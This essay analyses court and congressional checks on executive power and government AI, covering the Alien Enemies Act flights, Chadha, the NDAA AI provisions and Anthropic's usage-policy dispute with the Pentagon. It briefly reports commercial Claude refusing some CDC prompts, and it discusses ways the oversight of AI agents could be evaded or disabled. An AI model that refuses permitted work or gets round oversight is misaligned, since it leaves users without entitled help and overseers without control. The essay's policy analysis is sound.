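The case was randomly assigned to James Boasberg, the judge who had ruled against the FBI in the surveillance court in 2018. His account of the day, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), relies partly on flight-tracking data because the government would not give him the details. The times are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
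|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five detainees in Texas sued to stop their removal. Officials later drove scores of Venezuelans to an airport near Harlingen and began putting them on three planes. |
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg barred the removal of the five for 14 days. Officials took several of them off the planes. |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House published the proclamation. |
| 5:00 p.m. | A hearing began on whether to protect everyone in the same position. The government's lawyer said he did not know of any removals planned for the next two days. |
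| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourned so that the lawyer could find out. |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes left Harlingen. |
| Shortly after 6:00 p.m. | The hearing resumed, and the lawyer still had no flight details to share. |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg told the government to return anyone covered by his order, even from a plane in the air. |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issued a written order against "removing" them. |
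| 7:36 p.m. | A third plane left. The government says it carried only people removed under other laws. |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The first two planes landed in Honduras and waited there for several hours. |
| After midnight | They landed in El Salvador, where most of the passengers went into a large prison. |

Roll Call's *Judge starts contempt of court process over US immigration moves* (2025) reported that the flights carried more than 260 people that weekend and that the government removed 137 of them under the proclamation.

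The morning order shows that officials could get a judge's instruction to the airport quickly when they wanted to. They could also bring people back. Salvadoran officials refused to accept women or a Nicaraguan man, and according to sworn statements, the Americans flew eight women and the man back to the United States.

### The spoken order and the written one

The government said it had obeyed Boasberg's orders because, by its account, the first two planes had left American airspace before he spoke at 6:45. His written order forbade "removing" people, and if removal means taking someone out of the country, it was already complete for the people on those planes. Boasberg thought removal was complete only when the United States gave up custody, which happened hours after both orders. His spoken instruction to bring people back fits that reading, but his written order did not repeat it and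 only referred to the hearing.

On 16 April 2025, Judge Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. The Supreme Court had already set aside his order to halt the transfers, but under a 1967 precedent a party must obey even a mistaken order until a court reverses it. In a separate order in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Boasberg (2025) gave the government a week to start remedying the apparent violation or to name whoever had decided not to halt the transfers.

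Two Trump appointees on the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, stopped Boasberg's contempt inquiry four times in a year, according to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026). In between, the full court let him resume, and the government identified Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, as the person who decided not to return the flights. Boasberg next wanted to question two Justice Department lawyers. One, Erez Reuveni, had left the department and alleged that a senior official told colleagues the administration would ignore court orders. The appeals court stopped the inquiry before either could testify.

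In April 2026 Judges Neomi Rao and Justin Walker ordered Boasberg to end his criminal contempt inquiry. In their view, criminal liability "cannot turn on the unstated intentions" of a judge (Cole 2026, *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*). That rule is sound, because people deserve to know what will count as a crime. But Boasberg had stated his intention aloud to the government's lawyer, and the ruling prevented him from learning how officials had understood it.

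The full D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling in June, according to Eakin's *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe* (2026). It heard three hours of argument on 29 September, more than 18 months after the flights. The government's lawyer said that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job. He also argued that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) described judges who often seemed deeply sceptical of the government. The judges gave no date for a decision.

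Judges sometimes go further. In October 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held three senior officials in civil contempt after immigration officers rearrested a man whom a court had freed, according to *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026).

### The Supreme Court and the choice of Texas

On 7 April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the detainees had sued in the wrong way. They had to file habeas corpus petitions, which challenge detention, in the district where the government was holding them. For most, that meant Texas. The government decides where to hold people, so this rule gives it a good deal of control over which judges hear their cases.

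The justices also rejected the government's claim that it owed detainees almost no process. They required officials to give notice early enough for people "to actually seek habeas relief" before removal. Less than two weeks later, the government seemed about to remove a group from the Northern District of Texas. According to Vladeck, that was the only district whose judge did not immediately block removals in such a case.

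Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, sets out what happened next. At 12:34 a.m. Central Time on 18 April, lawyers asked the district judge for an emergency order. After more than 14 hours without one, they appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which dismissed the appeal that night. At 11:52 p.m. the Supreme Court told the government not to remove anyone in the group. According to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025), officials were loading detainees onto buses bound for the airport when the order came. On 16 May the justices held that about 24 hours' notice was too little and barred the government from removing that group under the Act while the case continued.

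The courts were at their most effective here, and Vladeck says there is no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the Act since the March flights. That result depended on lawyers working through the night and justices willing to rule near midnight. The people on the first two planes had the same legal arguments but were in the air before a judge could rule.

### Whether a gang can invade

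On 2 September 2025 a Fifth Circuit panel ruled two to one against Trump's proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act. "We find no invasion or predatory incursion," the majority wrote, as quoted in TRT World's *US court blocks Trump's use of 1798 wartime law*. The panel accepted the government's revised procedure for giving notice. District judges had disagreed about the proclamation, though not strictly along party lines. Of two Trump appointees, Fernando Rodriguez in Texas rejected it, while Stephanie Haines in Pennsylvania upheld it but required 21 days' notice.

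All 17 Fifth Circuit judges reheard the case in January 2026. Drew Ensign, for the government, argued that a predatory incursion is less than an invasion, and that courts interpreting other laws had found such an incursion when foreign fishing boats entered American waters. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod asked whether a president could use the Act against a "British invasion" by the Beatles. Ensign replied that the president could, that courts could not stop him, and that Congress would have to.

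On 13 August 2026 the court dismissed the appeal without answering the question. The government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, which the Supreme Court had expressly allowed, and no judge had certified the wider group as a class, so there was nobody left for the court to help. Judge James Ho agreed with the dismissal but would also have upheld the proclamation, because in his view judges should defer to a president who declares an invasion.

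Vladeck thinks the administration deliberately chose this ending to avoid a precedent against it. If he is right, it kept its reading of the Act available by giving up only three removals under the Act. The ACLU, which represented the detainees, says the Supreme Court's bar remains in force, according to La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026). But the justices had tied the bar to the Fifth Circuit's decision and any timely appeal, so it may not last. Other suits over the Act are pending.

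On 13 November 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review a separate proclamation that uses an "invasion" to deny asylum at the southern border, so it may soon say more about a president's power to declare one. Angelus News' *Supreme Court takes up White House ban on asylum claims* reports that a judge had ruled the policy unlawful but it stayed in effect during the appeals, and that the justices will probably not hear the case until spring 2027. By then the government will have applied its reading of the law for more than two years.

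### Questions that never reach a judge

The Venezuelans could show that the government was about to deport them, but people whom the state harms secretly often can't prove the harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people the NSA was likely to target, and some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court held by five to four that they lacked standing, the personal stake in a dispute that lets someone sue. Their injury had to be "certainly impending", and the majority thought it depended on too many guesses: that the NSA would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do so, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and intercept the challengers' own messages among them. Only the government could have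 confirmed most of those guesses.

Someone a government AI has flagged would face the same problem if she noticed only a delayed refund or an extra search at the airport. A company that supplies the AI may find it easier to sue, as Anthropic did in the dispute with the Pentagon that led to two rulings in 2026, but its interests differ from hers.

Even a plaintiff with standing may lack evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that can't continue without that information. The administration used the privilege to withhold the flight times, even though Boasberg had offered to receive them privately and officials had already reposted a three-minute video showing the planes, the runway, the guards' faces and the inside of the prison. The government would have a much stronger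 claim to the privilege for a military AI's instructions than it had for those flight times.

Courts also leave some "political questions" to the elected branches, which is what Ensign meant about the Beatles. This has some merit because judges have no intelligence service and could be badly wrong about a foreign threat. In 1948 the Supreme Court let the president decide whether the war with Germany was over for the purposes of the Act, but it accepted that judges could still interpret the Act's words. That division seems right. If judges must also accept the president's definition of an invasion, his reading becomes final without any court agreeing with it. A president could then argue that who counts as "armed enemies" at a polling place is a political question too.

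### One ruling and one AI used everywhere

Until 2025, a district judge might have responded to a claimant's win by issuing a universal injunction, an order that stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), which arose from the birthright citizenship order, the Supreme Court held by six to three that federal judges probably have no power to do this. A judge may order only what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Class actions remain available, and the Court did not decide whether judges may still cancel a regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules.

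An AI agent might handle benefit claims in every office in the country using a wrong definition of household income. If a claimant sued and won, a judge could, after *CASA*, order the agency to decide her case correctly. The agency could then list her as an exception and let the AI apply the old definition to millions of others. Software could keep using both definitions indefinitely, whereas human clerks would find them confusing and some would ask why there were two.

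The majority in *CASA* allowed courts to grant relief that also benefits people outside the case when the relief can't be divided. For example, a court order to turn down loud music helps the whole street, because nobody can lower the volume for one house alone. An argument that this exception covers an AI model shared by every office would usually fail, because engineers can change the model's instructions for one person without retraining it. Claimants seeking relief that also covers others would normally need a class action or a challenge to the regulation behind the definition.

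Rulings against the government in individual cases can leave a policy almost unchanged. According to The New Republic's *Federal Court Hands Trump Major Win on Detaining People Indefinitely*, judges ruled more than 21,150 times in a year against holding immigrants without a bond hearing. The government kept detaining others, and the full Fifth Circuit then voted ten to seven to reject the main constitutional argument for those rulings.

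Even a defeat in the Supreme Court may not end a dispute about what the law means. The justices struck down the birthright citizenship order in June 2026, and the administration issued another. In November a judge suggested that even Justice Samuel Alito's dissent contradicted the government's interpretation of the June decision, according to *Judge Cites Alito Dissent In Trump Birthright Order Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

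### A single judge or a random three

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that one district judge could change the conduct of every law-following AI in government. *CASA* makes that less likely but does not rule it out. On 22 June 2026 Texas sued the Justice Department over a Biden-era regulation that let immigration judges set cases aside. The department agreed with Texas, and Judge Reed O'Connor cancelled the regulation nationwide the same day, as IBTimes UK's *US Supreme Court Hands Trump Immigration Win* (2026) reports. He later refused to let several cities defend it, and in October the Supreme Court left his judgment in place while they appealed. If government AI agents had been following that regulation, a lawsuit in which both sides agreed would have changed the conduct of all of them within hours.

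Their proposed panel of three district judges, drawn at random nationwide, would stop litigants from choosing a sympathetic judge and stop the government from choosing one by moving a detainee to another state. It would not by itself help when both sides want the same result, as they did in O'Connor's court. In such cases, Congress would also have to guarantee that someone with opposing interests could take part.

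The panel filters out unusual readings but slightly strengthens readings that most judges already accept. If a share *p* of judges would accept a certain reading, the chance that at least two out of three do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That chance is under 3 per cent for a reading that 10 per cent of judges accept, and about 65 per cent for one that 60 per cent accept.

A president could gain control of more panels by appointing district judges. There are about 670 federal district judgeships, and Trump (in his first term) and Biden each filled between 170 and 190. A president who could rely on every appointee would control about 18 per cent of panels after filling 180 seats, and about 56 per cent after filling 360. Real appointees are much less predictable, as Rodriguez showed, but a president who cared mainly about the AI's legal reading could choose candidates on that basis. Congress could also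 create new judgeships for the president to fill.

Random draws can also produce unrepresentative panels. Three of the D.C. Circuit's 11 active judges are Trump appointees, so a random panel of three would include at least two of them about 15 per cent of the time. Such panels still stopped Boasberg repeatedly, with one panel issuing more than one of the orders, and the full court had to step in. AI disputes would need appeals just as much, and the Supreme Court would still have the final say, so the proposal would only spread power among district judges.

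Congress could make capture harder by requiring all three judges to agree before an AI gains power to do something new to people, but only two to restrict it. If 54 per cent of judges favoured a wider reading, a three-judge panel would unanimously adopt it about 16 per cent of the time. Some sensible new readings would also fail, and the government could reasonably complain that the rules favoured its opponents.

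A three-judge panel also takes time to assemble. On 15 March, Boasberg had under ten hours between learning of the case and the first take-off. The existing statute on three-judge courts, which now applies mainly to disputes over electoral districts, lets one judge issue a temporary restraining order until the panel meets. A panel for AI cases would need the same exception, so a single judge could still briefly stop every AI agent. If the panel met within days, that would be a smaller power than rewriting the law for all of them.

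### Building an AI to obey a court

In their 2026 essay, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to comply with court orders automatically. If an AI had been managing the removals, it would first have had to verify that an order was real. Anyone can forge a document with a judge's name on it, and people who wanted to stop government agents would have a reason to do so.

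Digital signatures are the obvious solution. The court uses a secret key to sign the exact text of an order. The agent checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single word. If the agency's own technicians maintain the agent's list of trusted keys, an official who dislikes a ruling can have the court's key deleted. The judiciary's administrative office could issue the keys, and Congress could require contractors to prevent an agency from changing the list on its own. Courts would also need much better security, since hackers have attacked their electronic filing system.

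A valid signature proves who issued an order but not what it requires. Boasberg's written order at 7:25 p.m. would have passed the check, but the agent would still have had to decide whether "removing" covered passengers who had left the country but not American custody. He had given a clearer instruction aloud at 6:45, but the agent would have had no signature to check. The agent would also need to know whether a higher court had intervened. On the night of 18 April, the Fifth Circuit panel dismissed the detainees' appeal without knowing that the Supreme Court was about to rule the other way.

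Automatic compliance is most practical for orders to stop. A judge could send a signed one-line instruction during a hearing, and the agent would start no new removals until it received the full text. If the judge was wrong or the order was forged, the government would usually lose only time. Turning back an aircraft depends on fuel, weather and other countries' airspace, and Boasberg left the method to the government, so a named official should have to make that decision and answer for it. Automatic stops would be too dangerous for some military systems, where a pause of a few minutes could kill people.

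None of this helps if the court learns of an action too late. Congress could apply the Supreme Court's notice requirement to the software itself, requiring an agent to notify the affected person and wait a set number of days before doing anything irreversible. This would be slower than the agency wanted, and the rule would need exceptions for real emergencies, which officials would be tempted to stretch. Officials could also avoid the rule by switching the agent off and carrying out the removals themselves.

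## Congress after the loss of the legislative veto

When the executive branch misreads a statute, Congress can rewrite it, as it did in 2015 for phone records and in 2016 for access to files by inspectors general. It does not have to wait for a lawsuit. For about fifty years, Congress also had a faster remedy, the legislative veto. This was a clause in a statute that let one or both chambers cancel an executive action without the president's signature. Such a clause would let either chamber cancel a government AI's new legal instructions by majority vote, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983, in a case about a student who had overstayed his visa.

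### The House vote against Jagdish Chadha

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States to study in 1966. His visa expired in 1972. The attorney general could suspend a deportation if the person had good character, had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship by leaving. An immigration judge, acting for the attorney general, decided that Chadha qualified.

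The statute required a report to Congress on each suspended deportation, and either chamber could cancel the suspension by resolution. Justice Lewis Powell noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress had the report on Chadha for about a year and a half and acted three days before its deadline. On 16 December 1975 the House cancelled the suspensions of Chadha and five others, out of 340 people whose deportations had been suspended. Members had no printed resolution and relied on a statement by its sponsor, Joshua Eilberg, that the six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. The House had therefore replaced an official's application of the statute with its own.

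The immigration service agreed with Chadha that the legislative veto clause was unconstitutional. It ordered him deported anyway, because it thought it had no power to overrule an act of Congress. A law-following AI would face the same choice whenever it had good reason to doubt that a statute was constitutional but no court had struck it down.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, held that the House had made law because its vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the attorney general. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in only a few listed cases, such as the Senate's approval of appointments. Otherwise both chambers must pass a bill and send it to the president. Burger accepted that the veto was convenient but wrote that the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency".

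Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained legislative vetoes. Without them, he argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand over power with no check on its use. He also denied that a veto was lawmaking, since it could only block what the executive had proposed. Congress had used the veto with some restraint, rejecting 23 of the 115 plans presidents submitted to reorganise the government.

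Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had judged six named people without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. That objection has little force against a veto over an AI system's legal instructions, because they are general rules. White's argument fits such instructions well, but Burger's reasoning rules out vetoes of general rules as well as vetoes of decisions about individuals.

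### The votes needed before and after 1983

Under a one-chamber veto, 218 representatives or 51 senators could cancel an action if everyone voted. Congress now has to pass a statute, and most bills need 60 senators to end debate. The president whose action Congress wants to cancel can then veto the statute. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. So 146 representatives or 34 senators can keep the president's interpretation in force, even though no one enacted it.

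Even a very large election victory does not give a party the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won at least 255 House seats in November 2026 and, with allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate. On those figures, they will still need 35 representatives and 12 senators from the president's party to override him.

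### The border emergency of 2019

In early 2019 Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. On 15 February he declared a national emergency, which let him invoke a statute on "military construction" in emergencies that require the armed forces. He planned to take $3.6 billion from other military building projects. The plan depended on treating the situation at the border as such an emergency and the wall as military construction.

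The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. It originally let both chambers of Congress end one by concurrent resolution, without sending it to the president. In 1985, because of *Chadha*, Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution, which must go to the president.

The House voted to end the emergency on 26 February by 245 to 182. The Senate agreed on 14 March by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans voting in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him on 26 March, short of the 286 votes it needed. Under the 1976 wording, the emergency would have ended on 14 March.

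Both chambers passed another resolution in September, the Senate by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate failed to override him. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office.

Members voted for various reasons, and none of these votes was strictly about the meaning of "military construction", though several of the Republican senators objected that Trump was taking money Congress had refused him. Majorities in both chambers had rejected his use of the act, but nothing they passed would have given an AI agent managing the wall contracts a legal reason to stop.

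### "Hostilities" in Libya and the Caribbean

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 contains one of the vetoes White listed, which would let Congress end a military operation by concurrent resolution. It also requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours after American forces enter "hostilities", and normally to end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress approves it. This time limit needs no vote, so *Chadha* did not affect it, but it depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which Congress did not define.

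American forces began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, and the 60 days ended in May. In June, Barack Obama's administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, escalation was unlikely, and the United States was using modest force. The *New York Times* reported that the acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel had disagreed, and that Obama had sided with Koh and the White House counsel.

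On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation. It then voted 238 to 180 against restricting the money for it. The two votes left the president's interpretation in place.

The issue returned with the boat strikes that began in September 2025. When the 60 days ran out in early November, the *Washington Post* reported that the head of OLC had told lawmakers the strikes were not hostilities. That is a separate question from whether the killings were lawful. American personnel were in little danger because the military mostly used drones launched from distant ships. The president did not need a veto this time, because the Senate had already voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes, and in November it rejected a similar one on Venezuela by 51 to 49.

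These readings have some merit, since Congress passed the resolution during the Vietnam War, when tens of thousands of Americans had died. But the text does not limit hostilities to fighting that endangers Americans, and the people on the boats were being attacked. If danger to American troops is the test, a force made up only of machines could fight for years without triggering the 60-day limit. A military AI that followed OLC's interpretation would have no reason to stop on day 61. Congress could define hostilities to include remote and autonomous attacks, but the president could veto the definition.

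### What Congress can use instead

Expiry dates come closest to restoring the veto. If a power ends on a fixed date, the president needs both chambers to renew it, and either chamber can let it lapse. Burger wrote that such limits "lie well within Congress' constitutional power". The U.S. Supreme Court also quoted James Madison's 1787 prediction that legislators would limit the duration of doubtful laws so that the laws would need renewal instead of repeal. Congress could give agencies two years' permission to use AI agents to search private records under a published reading of the law. A chamber that disliked a later reading could refuse to renew the permission.

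Agencies can get around an expiry date by relying on orders that outlast it, as they have with Section 702 since June 2026. They can also dismiss the staff who used to do the AI's work, so that letting its authority lapse would stop benefit payments or border checks.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on whether it applies to the restrictions on a weapon or to the permission to use it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that any detailed rules for autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit rules that may quickly become outdated. That would help if the rules were badly drafted, but if Congress could not agree on a replacement, the restrictions would disappear. Letting the permission to use the weapons expire would also force a review, but a deadlock would then leave the president with less power.

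A report-and-wait rule requires an agency to send Congress a plan and wait a set period before carrying it out. The Supreme Court approved such a rule in 1941. A similar rule might require an agency to submit any new legal interpretation 60 days before its AI agents applied it. That would make secret changes harder and give opponents time to sue, but Congress would still need a statute to stop the change. Officials could claim an emergency, call the change a technical update or not report it, as Trump did when he dismissed the inspectors general. A contractor could help enforce the wait by building agents that cannot apply new instructions until the period ends.

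Spending conditions give Congress more leverage because the president needs money every year and cannot veto one clause of a bill. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of the boat strikes. A condition on AI would have to cover use as well as purchase, since an agency can cheaply keep running a model it already has. The executive branch also interprets the conditions. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), Democrats were seeking a ban in December 2026 on spending for offensive operations against Iran that would still allow self-defence. If they succeed, the president's lawyers will be the first to decide which operations count as self-defence.

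Congress has also kept writing committee vetoes into statutes since *Chadha*, although presidents regard them as invalid. Agencies often comply because they want the committees' goodwill. In 1984, after Ronald Reagan's administration objected to one such clause, the House committee that funded NASA threatened to remove it along with the agency's freedom to exceed spending limits. NASA's head offered to seek the committees' approval informally instead, which both sides preferred.

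Informal agreements work only while the agency values its relationship with the committees. The Pentagon had long asked four committees for approval before moving large sums between programmes. In March 2019 it told them it was moving $1 billion to border fencing without asking for their approval. Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wrote back to refuse, but the Pentagon went ahead. Smith is in line to chair the committee again in January 2027. An informal agreement about AI might give him early warning of a new system, but it probably would not stop one that the president badly wanted.

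Hearings can expose a hidden interpretation if witnesses hand over the evidence. For AI, much of that evidence belongs to contractors. On 20 November 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their government work and to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) lists contract termination and exclusion from future contracts among the possible penalties.

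The order's stated reason is that agencies cannot work closely with companies if confidential exchanges may reach outsiders. That concern is fair for some exchanges, but the executive branch would decide which ones qualify. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Until a court rules, an AI developer that receives a subpoena for a system's legal instructions risks being held in contempt if it refuses and losing its government business if it complies.

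### AI in the defence bills of 2026 and 2027

Congress has legislated on government AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which it treats as must-pass. The act for fiscal year 2026 has nearly two dozen AI provisions. The bill for 2027 was still in negotiation in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
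| 2026 act, section 1061 | The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons | In force |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | A Pentagon team must create a standard way to assess AI models | In force; framework due June 2027, assessments due January 2028 |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | Senior officials must plan for advanced AI and its safeguards | In force; report due 31 January 2027 |
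| Senate committee's 2027 bill | Detailed rules on autonomous weapons and a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Democrats blocked debate in July; negotiators are merging it with the House bill |
| House 2027 bill | AI incident reporting and an updated policy on autonomous systems | Passed the House on 22 July; now in the same negotiations |

In the 2026 act Congress mainly told the Pentagon to write rules. Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1533 leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Its duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude an AI that directs troop movements for a dozen officers at one headquarters. Section 1535 requires a committee, but at the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, nothing public showed whether it existed.

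The Senate committee's draft goes further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that operators can supervise autonomous systems and shut them down, and that the systems keep records of how they select targets and comply with international law, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. This is close to requiring law-following AI, but a duty to comply does not settle whose interpretation of the law prevails.

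The draft would also write into law the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Congressional Research Service analyst whom Basumallik and colleagues cite reads the standard as allowing a person to assess an area, release a weapon and let it operate on its own. The draft does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its own policy. It relies on a testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In June, Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite the policy within 90 days, long before Congress could agree on a version.

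Republicans on the committee accepted text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, so the subject is not purely partisan. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed language on human responsibility for lethal force. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills, but none appears to have had a floor vote. Unlike the committee's draft, Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons.

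Domestic surveillance has received less attention. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against it less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticises the annual defence bill for not addressing surveillance and targeting systems that contractors own. For example, the data company Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army.

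The negotiators may still drop or weaken any of this. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted that the 2027 bill would eventually pass, but would not reach either floor before December. The bill's main obstacles were the level of defence spending and the war with Iran. Smith was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

### Approving systems and receiving their reports

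O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems before agencies use them for certain tasks. *Chadha* allows this if Congress gives its approval by statute. Either chamber could then block a system by declining to pass the statute, and the president could not veto that refusal.

Congress tried something similar with deportations. From 1924 it had to pass a separate bill for each deportable person it wanted to let stay, and members found the work intolerable. In 1948 Congress switched to approving the attorney general's suspensions by a vote of both chambers, which was almost as burdensome. That experience led to the one-chamber veto, which the House then used against Chadha on the basis of a short speech. Chief Justice Burger doubted that Representative Eilberg, who introduced the resolution, had understood how it worked.

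AI systems would be harder to review because developers update them often, and Congress would have to decide whether each new version needed another vote. It also lacks technical staff, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Congress would do better to vote only on a few dangerous uses, such as directing troops inside the United States, and to specify in the statute which laws the AI must obey and whose interpretation it must follow. An agency could still avoid a vote by describing the AI as an adviser to a human officer, even if the officer accepts everything it recommends.

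O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI systems that send live updates to congressional committees or comply with subpoenas automatically. Because a committee could not read every action an agency's AI agents took, a more useful update would be a notice that an agent had begun treating drug cartels as "armed enemies". A Senate bill, S. 4656, instead lists worrying behaviour, including deception and "unauthorized autonomous action". An agent that faithfully followed a bad legal opinion would be acting with authorisation, so reports should also cover changes in the law it applies.

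The president would probably claim that such reports disclosed privileged advice, and his officials could configure the agent not to produce them. Congress would also need a right to publish the interpretation, because the reports would be of little use if members could not discuss them in public, as Wyden could not with the phone records.

The objection that Congress lacks time is the easier one to answer, because one member can achieve a lot by asking a good question. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee that section 1535 requires. The objection that Congress lacks will is harder to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Congress as divided by party rather than united in defence of its own powers, and the votes on Libya and the boat strikes support that description. Congress would have to do less under a permission that expires than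 under the other remedies, because a divided chamber could end the permission without passing anything.

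## Anthropic, the Pentagon and rules written by developers

Companies that sell AI to the government write the terms of sale, so they can limit how it uses their models without a vote in Congress. Many publish a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Anthropic kept terms that barred the US military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company three days to drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration tried to shut it out of federal work, and two courts then disagreed about whether that was legal.

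### How a usage policy restricts a customer

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow certain values, running software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making customers promise not to use it for listed purposes. Since March 2025 the military has used a different version, Claude Gov, which Judge Rita Lin described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitoring software can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the risk scores the software records. The company also can't read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Lin therefore called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

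The model decides first whether a request is allowed when it has been trained to refuse, and the customer decides first when the limit is a contract term. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency could not get past the refusals until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon decides first. If an analyst used it to trace ten thousand phones near a border, a few hundred of them belonging to Americans, Pentagon lawyers would decide whether that was "mass surveillance of Americans", because nobody at Anthropic would know about the search. If the company found out, it could sue for breach of contract, but the government might invoke the state secrets privilege. It would be more practical for Anthropic to withhold its next model.

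The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, Michael had a point, since a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. A contract could avoid the problem by listing exceptions for such emergencies in advance.

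Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A company that can't see what its customer is doing has few ways besides asking to check whether the customer is following their contract.

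### From negotiation to blacklist

The restrictions caused little trouble for a long time. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the version of the usage policy that applied to the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

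The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

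Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

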